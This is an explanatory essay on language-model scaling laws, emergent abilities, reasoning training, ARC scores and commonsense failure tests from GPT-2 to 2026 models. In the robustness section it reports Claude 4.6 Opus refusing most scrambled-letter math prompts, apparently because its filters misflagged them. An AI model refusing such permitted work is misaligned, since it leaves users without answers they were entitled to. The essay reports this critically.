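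In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers of many sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion (about the size of GPT-2), and measured each one's loss on text it had not seen. They varied the amount of training data from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, as well as the shape of the network, the length of text it could look back over, and the amount of text per training step. All the training text came from an enlarged version of GPT-2's collection of web pages. Most runs had the same number of steps and the same learning-rate schedule, which makes the training algorithm's adjustments smaller as it nears the end.

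Shape hardly mattered. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower ones. Size, data and computing power mattered a great deal, and the loss followed a power law in each of them as long as the other two were not holding the model back. For computing power $C$, spent in the best way, the law is:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}, \qquad C_c \approx 3.1\times10^{8}$$

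The unit of $C$ is the petaflop/s-day, a day's work for a machine that does $10^{15}$ operations per second. The loss is in nats, which use natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. GPT-3 used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The formula gives the loss for that amount, and for ten times as much:

$$\left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{3{,}640}\right)^{0.050}\approx 1.76 \qquad\qquad \left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{36{,}400}\right)^{0.050}\approx 1.57$$

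Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by 11 percent from any starting point, because $10^{-0.050}\approx 0.89$. For example, a model's perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens it is in effect choosing among, would fall from about 5.8 to 4.8. Halving the loss would take six tenfold increases, or a million times the computing power.

This formula can't hold forever, because it lets the loss fall to zero and real text is partly random. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this but saw no flattening in the range they tested. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula with a floor:

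$$L(N,T) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{T^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the floor, an estimate of the entropy of text, which the fit puts at 1.69 nats. The second term is the penalty for a network of limited size, and the third is for limited training. The table applies the fitted formula to two DeepMind models that used the same computing power.

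| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 nats | 0.25 nats |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 nats | 0.16 nats |

Gopher was far too big for the amount of data it was trained on. Chinchilla, with a quarter as many parameters, scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. That was over 7 points higher than Gopher's score. Chinchilla also beat GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters.

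Developers had built such lopsided models partly on the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended using a tenfold increase in computing power to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice looks odd given their own exponents, which imply that doubling the data lowers the loss slightly more than doubling the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues favored size because larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

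Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each for a tenfold increase in compute. They traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated the results of short training runs from the middle of longer ones, when the learning rate was still high and the loss was higher than in a run planned to end there. This made short runs look worse than they were and skewed the estimate toward increasing model size over data.

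The correction affected both sides of the debate, which had been arguing about parameter counts. These turned out to be a poor measure of how good a model was. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter and Chinchilla on 20, so GPT-3's failures were weaker evidence about the limits of its size than they seemed. But the correction also meant that developers would run short of good text sooner than Kaplan's advice implied.

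According to OpenAI's GPT-4 report, the company accurately forecast the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. But neither formula describes what a model with a given loss can do.

### Where GPT-3 jumped and where it stayed poor

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and tested them on dozens of tasks. The loss followed the earlier trend, with only slight departures, for another hundredfold increase in computing power. Average accuracy over 42 tests rose steadily with size, and fastest when the prompt contained several examples, but results on individual tasks varied widely.

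| Task | GPT-3, few-shot | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 86.4% | 68.0%, the earlier record |
| Two-digit addition | 100% | About 50%, the 13-billion version |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% | Under 10%, the 13-billion version |
| SAT word analogies | 65.2% | 57%, the average college applicant |
| RACE (high-school reading exams) | 46.8% | 90.0%, the best fine-tuned model |
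| Word in Context | 49.4% | 50%, guessing |
| Spelling a reversed word forwards | 0.4% | No smaller model could do it either |

Other researchers had noticed that doubling a model's size raised the LAMBADA record by only 1.5 percent, and had concluded that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the record by 18 points. It scored 76.2 percent without examples in the prompt, and adding them raised its score by ten points because they showed it that the answer should be exactly one word. The same examples lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points.

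The jump in arithmetic was the most striking. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorized the answers. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake people make when they are really adding.

GPT-3 was weakest at comparing two pieces of text. On Word in Context, a test of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the task without success. They suspected the problem was that GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, and they suggested building an equally large model that works in both directions. In informal tests, they also found that GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge.

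### "Not bending" or "banal"

Gwern had expected a model of about 100 billion parameters and thought the curves would be bending by then. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size and still on the trend. *The Scaling Hypothesis* therefore recommends scaling to trillions of parameters, which Gwern considered affordable. From the graphs, Gwern guessed that a model with 10 trillion would master WinoGrande, a hard test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

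Gwern also thought the standard tests missed most of the improvement. Gwern had to read 50 to 100 poems by the largest GPT-2 to find one worth showing, but only three to five by GPT-3. Gwern suggested a better test would be something like the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet.

Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number appears to be in bits and the second in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the drop was roughly a quarter. This correction helps Gwern's case, because the further cut of about 30 percent that Gwern wondered about would be slightly larger than that drop.

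nostalgebraist complained in *GPT-3* (2020), subtitled "a disappointing paper", that OpenAI had built an enormous model and then mostly reproduced the scores of BERT, whose large version is 500 times smaller. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 and a fine-tuned BERT-Large 69.0. The best fine-tuned model scored 89.0.

The comparison is less damning than it sounds, because BERT-Large had trained on about 125,000 solved examples, while GPT-3 saw 32 per task. nostalgebraist replied that BERT can also manage with 10 to 100 examples, with enough effort. But someone has to repeat that effort for each task, and ends up with a separate copy of BERT for each, whereas a GPT-3 user only had to write a new prompt. The comparison was therefore a fair objection to claims about GPT-3's intelligence, but a poor guide to its usefulness. In a later review of the 2020 post,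 nostalgebraist admitted assuming that nobody would prompt a model for practical work, and being "blindsided" when OpenAI sold GPT-3 for that purpose.

nostalgebraist's objection to prompting itself has held up better. To find out whether a mouse can solve a maze, an experimenter puts food at the end. A language model that only continues text has no such incentive to answer correctly. A few-shot score therefore mixes two abilities: guessing what the tester wants and doing it. nostalgebraist pointed out that this biases the results in two ways. At any given size, prompting underestimates what a model can do. But larger models are also better at guessing what the tester wants, so comparing sizes overestimates how much their ability at the task has grown.

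The pseudonymous researcher janus found evidence for this in French-to-English translation. When GPT-3 failed without examples, it often produced a blank line or more French rather than an attempted translation. An average score cannot distinguish a model that translates badly from one that can translate well but was not prompted effectively. In a reply to nostalgebraist's essay, janus reported a clearer case, in which GPT-3 sorted lists of five integers correctly 28 percent of the time when the prompt described the task in words, 50 percent with ten examples, and 76 percent with no examples but a prompt that looked like documentation for the programming language Python.

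nostalgebraist wanted researchers to test large models by fine-tuning them or by making them part of a system that learns to get a reward. By the time the essay appeared, its author had found a March 2021 paper that did something close to this for smaller GPT models. Given a prompt tuned by a training algorithm, they matched BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE.

nostalgebraist's forecast that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal" was based partly on experience. nostalgebraist ran a bot on the blogging site Tumblr, moved it to a larger model three times, and read tens of thousands of the models' outputs. Each move made a barely noticeable difference. The larger models wrote for longer before producing nonsense, but the nonsense was just as bad. One GPT-3 sample begins as a faultless encyclopedia entry on a Harry Potter film, then moves into an invented plot in which Dumbledore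 dies and then greets Harry in the hospital, followed by a cheerful review. nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 would make this mistake "a little less often", and that such models would automate routine language work but achieve little through abstract reasoning.

### Sudden abilities, or all-or-nothing scoring?

If nostalgebraist was right, abilities should grow gradually, and some apparent leaps did turn out to be gradual. OpenAI had reported that its models with 100 million parameters identified every US president as George Washington, and that models needed about 3 billion to get the order right. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 models a dated list of presidents and checked how highly they ranked the correct next name. The small models seldom ranked it first but often had it in their top ten.

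*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases that looked like real leaps. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On MMLU, for example, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

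Word in Context was another case. GPT-3 had done no better than chance on it, and its builders had proposed a redesigned model that read in both directions. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance while still reading only from left to right, so more scale had been enough without the redesign. GPT-3's failure may also have been partly due to its prompts, which nostalgebraist considered especially poor for this task.

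Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the leaps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit sum and gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is $p^5$:

| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
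| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

If only perfect answers count, steady improvement on each digit looks like a sudden leap. Quanta Magazine reported that when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave partial credit, larger models predicted more of the digits correctly, with no leap. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that there was no evidence of the whole being "greater than the sum of its parts".

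All-or-nothing scoring explains some apparent leaps better than others. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six tasks with apparent leaps, the loss on the correct answer improved well before the score did. But they also pointed out that leaps occur on multiple-choice questions, which have no long answer to get partly right. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks that still jump sharply when scored with partial credit, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English.

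The best evidence against the mirage explanation is in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). They trained more than 30 models, keeping the text, the tokens and the design the same, and compared them by loss instead of size. Models with equal loss did about equally well on 12 tests, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly. On eight tests, performance rose smoothly as the loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exams and two of math word problems, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

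Du and colleagues still found a threshold when they measured the probability a model assigned to the correct exam answer, a score with no built-in cutoff. Their loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to their data and tokenization, so it can't be compared with Chinchilla's loss.

Chance can also affect whether a network of a given size gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes networks that were trained on addition from different random starting points and then tested on longer sums. The results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average, even on a continuous score.

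Gwern and nostalgebraist were each right about some tasks. The scoring dispute matters less for usefulness than it seems, because a payroll program that gets four digits out of five right is worthless. Forecasting was difficult because the quantities that changed smoothly with scale were not the ones people cared about. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss in advance, but nobody knew at what loss a model would start to pass exams.

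### What neither forecast included

Both forecasts assumed that future models would work much as GPT-3 did, only larger. The first big departure, chain-of-thought prompting, needed no new training. An updated edition of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as including the intermediate reasoning, as well as the answers, in the prompt's examples. Suppose 12 people are on a bus, 4 get off, 8 get on, and then half of the passengers leave. A model given a plain prompt would answer immediately, while one given a chain-of-thought prompt would write that 12 minus 4 is 8, 8 plus 8 is 16, and half of 16 is 8.

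Writing out intermediate results helps because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task may need at least about as many layers as it has sequential steps, and GPT-3 has 96 layers. When the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read it back and use all its layers again for the next step. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) showed how much earlier prompts had understated what models could do. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised an InstructGPT model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 percent, without changing its parameters.

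That strongly supports nostalgebraist's view that models could do more than prompts had shown, and it is evidence against the prediction that little would come of their reasoning. Scale also mattered, since in the experiments that Wei and colleagues reviewed, chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more.

The second departure was to train models to reason. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics or code with tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, a program checks the results so that no person has to rate them, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the first widely known model trained this way. It solved 74 percent of the problems on a qualifying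 exam for the US mathematics olympiad, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 12 percent. Accuracy rose with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the time the model spent on each answer. This gave developers another quantity to scale, which the curves of 2020 had not included.

ARC, the kind of test Gwern had asked for in 2020, shows the change. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. According to ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, scores rose from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024 an early version of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with about 170 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained it on many of the public practice puzzles. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored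 only 3 percent, as Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive worlds that come without instructions, so the solver has to discover the goal by acting. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every world and the leading models scored under 1 percent, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra received verified scores of 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup.

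Such scores don't translate directly into usefulness. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared models' results on the first two ARC tests with users' preferences and with practical tasks such as answering programming questions, and found only a limited relationship. Their evidence is a few charts of models from 2025 or earlier. They recommend measuring how widely and reliably a model performs across many tasks instead of relying on one test of intelligence. The ARC results are still important to the dispute of 2020, though, because skeptics expected these systems to fail at tasks whose rules a solver has to discover on the spot.

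### Was it scale or the additions?

Marcus warned in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that scaling laws were observations that might not last, and that they measured word prediction instead of comprehension. He argues that scale did not produce the later successes. In his view, developers found that bigger text predictors were not enough, added reinforcement learning and conventional software, and then credited scale.

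The record on ARC supports him. Four years of larger models and better data raised scores by 5 points, while a few months of reasoning training raised them by about 70. The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the setup around the model, with no change in its size. An experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek applied it to a finished text predictor, without human examples of reasoning, and the model's score on the same olympiad qualifier rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

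But DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion parameters instead of 671 billion, and it reached only 47 percent. The two models differed in more than size, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with the finding that chain-of-thought prompting needed a large model. The additions seem to multiply what pretraining provides. If so, the gains can't be divided between scale and the additions. Developers have also scaled up the additions themselves.

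Marcus's point therefore counts heavily against the text-only claim but much less against the scaling hypothesis, which never required models to be trained by predicting text. In 2020, *The Scaling Hypothesis* had already described a hypothetical agent built around a transformer 100 times larger, which would learn and plan across thousands of tasks, including coding. These results best support the component claim, and nostalgebraist too had allowed that language models might end up as parts of an AGI.

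It is also doubtful whether the new systems are still text predictors. They write one token at a time, as before, but the probabilities they assign to tokens now mean something different. Suppose a web page poses a hard integral and most of the replies get it wrong. A good predictor of that page would give most of its probability to wrong answers, while a model trained on checked answers would give most of it to the right one and so have a higher loss on the page.

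## Tests built to make the models fail

A model can score higher on average and still make mistakes that no adult would make. Marcus and Davis thought such mistakes were better evidence than average scores, so they wrote short questions about everyday life that they expected language models to get wrong. Other people then tried the same questions on each new model. By spring 2023, GPT-4 answered the best-known ones correctly, but the two sides still disagreed about what that meant.

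### Keys, towns and grape juice

In his January 2020 article for The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, Marcus gave GPT-2 unfinished sentences to complete. Besides the sums about trophies and cookies, he tried prompts that required keeping track of an object. In one, the narrator leaves some keys in a pub and goes home. GPT-2's completion put the keys "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere".

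GPT-2 had given the right language for famous cities such as Rome. To test whether it had learned a general rule, Marcus tried five places that web pages mention less often. It got only the Spanish city of Figueres right, and one in five is about the same rate as on his benchmark. The correct answer may have been luck, since GPT-2 also answered "Spanish" for Cleveland and Trenton.

The answers also changed from one try to the next. Marcus told GPT-2 that a man came from Delphi, in Greece, and a woman from Venice, then had it complete a sentence about the man's most likely language. In three tries it answered Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic. Marcus concluded that the model had no clear sense of what the words meant.

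When GPT-3 came out, Marcus and Davis asked OpenAI for access and did not get it, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts in August 2020. Their magazine article printed six failures. In the best known, you pour yourself some cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. You can't smell anything because you have a cold, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis explained that phrases like this often follow sentences about being thirsty and unable to smell, and that GPT-3 had not worked out whether the mixture was dangerous.

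The complete list of prompts contains better evidence for this explanation than the article does. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis also tried the story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant. In GPT-3's endings at the same setting, the drinker went to the hospital in all three cases and died only after drinking the grape juice. The ending seems to have depended much more on the shape of the story than on the liquid. But the story sounds like a cautionary tale, and in one run GPT-3 added a moral about knowing what you drink. Many people asked to finish it would also suspect that something was wrong with the juice.

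The list has 157 tests, made from about 80 different prompts, nearly all run at two settings. Marcus and Davis graded 71 answers as successes, 16 as flawed and 70 as failures, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and had dropped the ones that the game answered reasonably. They kept no record of how many they dropped. If GPT-3 failed on 40 of the 80 remaining prompts and would have passed all the dropped ones, its failure rate on everything they wrote would be 40 percent with 20 dropped prompts and about 7 percent with 500.

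### New models, old questions

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought that such lists went out of date quickly. In *My Bet* (2022) he described a cycle in which a company releases a model, Marcus or someone else finds trivial tasks that it fails, a bigger model does those tasks a year or two later, and the critics find slightly harder ones. In June 2022 he put the published questions to the newest version of GPT-3. It correctly answered between five and seven of nine questions that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. He gave it 4.5 out of 6 on the failures from the magazine article. He also asked a question similar to each of the GPT-2 ones, to check that OpenAI had not added the published answers by hand.

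Alexander blamed some of the remaining errors on the questions. The new model still completed "I grew up in Trenton" by claiming to speak fluent Spanish. But an American writing in English has little reason to mention speaking English, so Spanish is a sensible guess about how the text continues. When he asked for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered English.

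In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that any given question was now more likely to get a right answer, but he still saw no model of the world behind the answers. He expected GPT-4 to fail in the same areas, though it might take "three paragraphs in a prompt rather than one to break it". Davis had made GPT-3 fail on his first try, even with the instruction to think step by step. He asked when Sally's dead cow would be alive again. GPT-3 answered that someone must bury the cow, that a new cow takes nine months to be born, and that Sally's cow would therefore be alive again in nine months.

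Alexander replied that he too expected people to find plenty of failures in GPT-4, and he turned down a bet that Marcus had offered on it. But he argued that because GPT-3 made fewer mistakes than the much smaller GPT-2, its remaining mistakes were no reason to think that a still larger model would keep making them. He also put the questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, while GPT-3 got 63 percent. One child is a tiny sample, but the comparison weakens Marcus's inference, because people don't take a five-year-old's silly answers as evidence that she has no model of the world.

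Davis and Marcus raised a more damaging objection to Alexander's test. He had retried only questions that GPT-3 got wrong in 2020, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Because GPT-3's answers are sampled randomly, the test could also show improvement where there was none. If GPT-3 had a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly and never improved, about half of its failures would still become successes on a second try.

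Davis and Marcus (2022) therefore reran the whole list in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, and counted 40 successes, 8 flawed answers and 32 failures on 80 prompts. The success rate had risen from 45 to 50 percent, which they called "only a slight improvement", although the new answers were much less bizarre. Some answers had got worse. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly worked out that six frogs on a log, minus two and plus three, make seven, but in 2022 it answered five.

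These totals combine results from different temperature settings. The temperature controls how randomly the program chooses the next token, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one. In 2020 Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, at temperature 0 and at 0.7. Davis and Marcus used only 0.7 in 2022. Their grades for the first 22 prompts, leaving out one version with a typing mistake, are as follows.

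| Run | Successes | Flawed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020, temperature 0 | 14 | 1 | 7 |
| August 2020, temperature 0.7 (21 prompts) | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| June 2022, temperature 0.7 | 8 | 5 | 9 |

At equal temperature, the number of successes on these prompts rose from two to eight. The newer model looks worse when compared with the 2020 answers at temperature 0. So the "slight" improvement, at least on these prompts, is the average of a large gain and a loss that have more to do with the settings than with the model. Even the comparison at equal temperature is rough, because the 2020 runs also penalized repeated words and the critics did the grading themselves. They failed GPT-3 for having a diner ask a neighbor to share a spoon, saying that nobody does this in a restaurant, even though their own prompt had the diner trying to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses.

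### What a single answer can show

One of the six printed failures shows how much can depend on the temperature. You want to serve dinner in the living room, but the table is wider than the doorway, and GPT-3 suggests removing the door and sawing it in half. Suppose the model gave these probabilities to four ways of continuing (the figures are invented):

| Continuation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remove the door | 40% |
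| Take off the table's legs | 25% |
| Tip the table on its side | 20% |
| Take the table apart | 15% |

The last three answers are all sensible, so with random sampling the model gives a good answer 60 percent of the time. At temperature 0 it removes the door every time, and repeating the question would never show a tester that the model is more likely than not to deal with the table when its answers are sampled. The discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* reports that some of the errors in circulation had arisen in this way.

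Randomness can be just as misleading in the other direction. If a model answers correctly 90 percent of the time, 80 prompts will produce about eight failures, more than enough for an article that prints six. The lists include two cases in which GPT-3 failed at one temperature setting and succeeded at another, and the article printed the failure. The sawn door came from temperature 0, while at 0.7 GPT-3 had sensibly taken the table apart. The answer in which stirring lemonade with a cigarette leads to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America came from 0.7, and Marcus and Davis had graded the answer at temperature 0 as a success. Readers could discover this only because Marcus and Davis published everything. Davis was similarly open about his later collection, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, which he described as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and which leaves out about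 ten right answers to one of its stories.

People who wanted to show off the models also selected examples, and often said less about doing so. According to Marcus's article in The Gradient, The Economist's journalists left out four less coherent or less funny answers for every one they used in an interview with GPT-2 printed in December 2019. Retrying has the same effect, because a model with a 30 percent chance of success on each try gets at least one right answer in five tries 83 percent of the time.

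A single failure therefore shows that a given model can go wrong with a given wording and setting. It is weak evidence of whether the model could do the task with a better prompt, and weaker evidence of what its successors could do. A single success on an open question can be stronger evidence, because there are countless wrong answers and a model is unlikely to hit the right one by luck. Luck is more likely when there are only a few possible answers. Marcus and Davis found that GPT-3 got the grape juice question right if they reworded it as a choice between a dangerous mixture and a safe one, but guessing at random would give the right answer half the time.

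They also had a good answer to people who kept finding wordings that worked, which was that nobody can tell in advance which ones will. That doesn't settle whether GPT-3 contained the knowledge that grape juice is harmless, but the question hardly matters to someone who wants to rely on the answer. The failure lists were always better evidence against the usefulness of GPT-3 at the time than about where the technology would lead.

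### Whether the answers had leaked

Testers reused the published questions because this made comparison easy, but a published question may also end up in the next model's training data. In *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), the economist Gary Smith concluded that OpenAI's 40 contractors were correcting bad answers by hand. In January 2022 he had asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed, and got contradictory answers, including a question about whether he had a TV. In March, GPT-3 advised against it. Two of Marcus and Davis's prompts also got better answers, and the answers to several of Smith's new questions improved overnight.

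OpenAI denied it, and Smith withdrew the claim. Much of the change since January more likely came from OpenAI's switch to InstructGPT at the end of that month. One commenter suggested that random sampling had misled Smith about the overnight changes. The commenter asked the model several times whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, one of the questions that had apparently been fixed, and one of the answers was that either would do.

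Some readers remained suspicious. In *Humans pretending to be robots pretending to be human*, a discussion of Smith's claim, one of them repeatedly asked whether sour milk improves grape juice and always got the exact answer Smith had published, even with the randomness turned all the way up. A question about wine and sour cream got a vague reply about personal taste. The reader took this as a sign that a person had supplied the first answer. That might be true, but a model can also assign one sentence a very high probability, and people may well disagree more about wine. Another commenter drew the more useful lesson that only new questions can show how a model handles unfamiliar material.

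The same doubt came up when someone gave GPT-4 the 15 questions from Alexander's post. According to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, it answered all of them correctly. A commenter suspected that OpenAI had put the questions into the training data. Another pointed out that the web pages about these prompts mostly repeat GPT-3's wrong answers, so a model that only copied its training text should have said that the drinker was dead. This is a good argument against copying, but it doesn't rule out leakage, because Marcus and Davis's list also includes the right answers, such as tipping the table or taking off its legs.

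Two further checks suggest that leakage was a minor factor. One participant in the discussion reworded a couple of the questions, and GPT-4 did just as well. *ChatGPT 4 solved all the gotcha problems I posed*, by a different author, reports that GPT-4 correctly answered every question in a separate set. ChatGPT had got most of them wrong four months earlier, in December 2022. Marcus still found new failures, as both he and Alexander had expected. For example, GPT-4 had trouble picking out the third word of a sentence. But commenters blamed this on how models read text in tokens, which is a much narrower fault than having no model of the world.

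### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by taking a large set of questions, altering them all according to a fixed rule, and counting every answer. If a model really works out its answers, changes that leave the method the same shouldn't affect its accuracy much.

In 2023, researchers described an early result of this kind, the "reversal curse". A model trained on the sentence "Ana Ruiz is the mayor of Oakfield" (an invented example) often could not answer the question "Who is the mayor of Oakfield?" The cause seemed to be how training stores facts, because the same models could answer when the sentence was in the prompt.

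GSM-Symbolic applies the idea to arithmetic. Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. A model might remember that someone who has 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5 is left with 19, but it has to calculate the answer if the problem changes to 7 boxes of 8 pencils with 9 given away. They made 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models. Scores fell consistently, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

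Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models, all publicly downloadable. With only 100 original problems, luck can shift a score of 80 percent by up to about 4 points in a typical run. After allowing for this and for differences in difficulty between problems, they found a statistically significant change in only eight models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had said, and this explained the effect in about half of those eight. In five of the eight, the effect disappeared whenever the researchers changed the prompt format.

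The eight models are small, with roughly nine billion parameters or fewer, so even the effects that remain are poor evidence about language models in general. But a nonsignificant result doesn't prove that nothing changed, and a test with only 100 original problems would miss a small drop. Długosz and colleagues also left out the part of the original study with the most striking result, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that didn't affect the answer. In the pencil problem, the clause might be that three of the pencils are shorter than the rest. A model that subtracts three is using every number in the problem, whether or not it is relevant. Such clauses cut accuracy by up to 65 percent, according to *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026).

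Other researchers kept the rules of a problem the same and made it longer. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes tests with the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A program can check every move as well as the final position. This was the main puzzle in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-discussed paper of June 2025 which found that reasoning models did well with a few disks and then collapsed to almost no correct solutions as the number grew. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution has

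$$2^n - 1$$

moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767. Critics replied that the models were running out of room. At ten tokens a move, the solution for 15 disks would fill more than 300,000 tokens, which was more than those models could write in one answer. A short program solves the puzzle for any number of disks, and the models could write that program. The critics were right about the largest puzzles. The smaller ones fit comfortably, so failures there do count against the models' ability to follow a procedure by hand, though few people would get through 1,023 moves without a slip either.

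Changing the text of a problem is considerably less likely to make more recent models fail. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took two years of problems from the AIME, the olympiad qualifier OpenAI had used to test o1, and distorted them in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, they spelled every word backwards or shuffled two problems together letter by letter. Nearly every prompt explained how to undo the distortion, and a person with pen and paper could do it. The researchers ran each problem 8 times on the three commercial models and 16 times on the five open ones, which removes much of the element of chance that was a problem in the earlier exchange.

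| Model | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B (open) | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B (open) | 53% |

Claude's loss came from refusing most of the prompts with scrambled letters, perhaps because its safety filters wrongly flagged them as attempts to trick it. Those refusals are not evidence about its ability to reason, but a user with a scrambled problem would still have gone without an answer. The open models' losses may also be somewhat exaggerated. Golikov and colleagues stopped every answer to a distorted problem at 32,000 tokens, some of which went to unscrambling, and counted unfinished answers as wrong.

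Even the stronger models had odd weak spots. Gemini solved 99 percent of one year's problems when the text ran back and forth across a grid in rows, but only 65 percent when it ran up and down in columns. In a separate test with a much higher token limit, Golikov and colleagues gave the models several ordinary, unrelated problems at once and graded only the last. All the open models did worse on it than they would have on the same kind of problem alone, while the commercial models were less affected.

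Newer models than GPT-5.4 had appeared by December 2026, so current systems can probably do better than its loss of 3 percent. A loss that small is already hard to reconcile with the idea that they rely on the familiar wording of a problem. But competition mathematics has definite answers that developers can use in training, and none of these controlled tests covers the subjects Marcus asked about: lemonade, laundry and what to wear to court.

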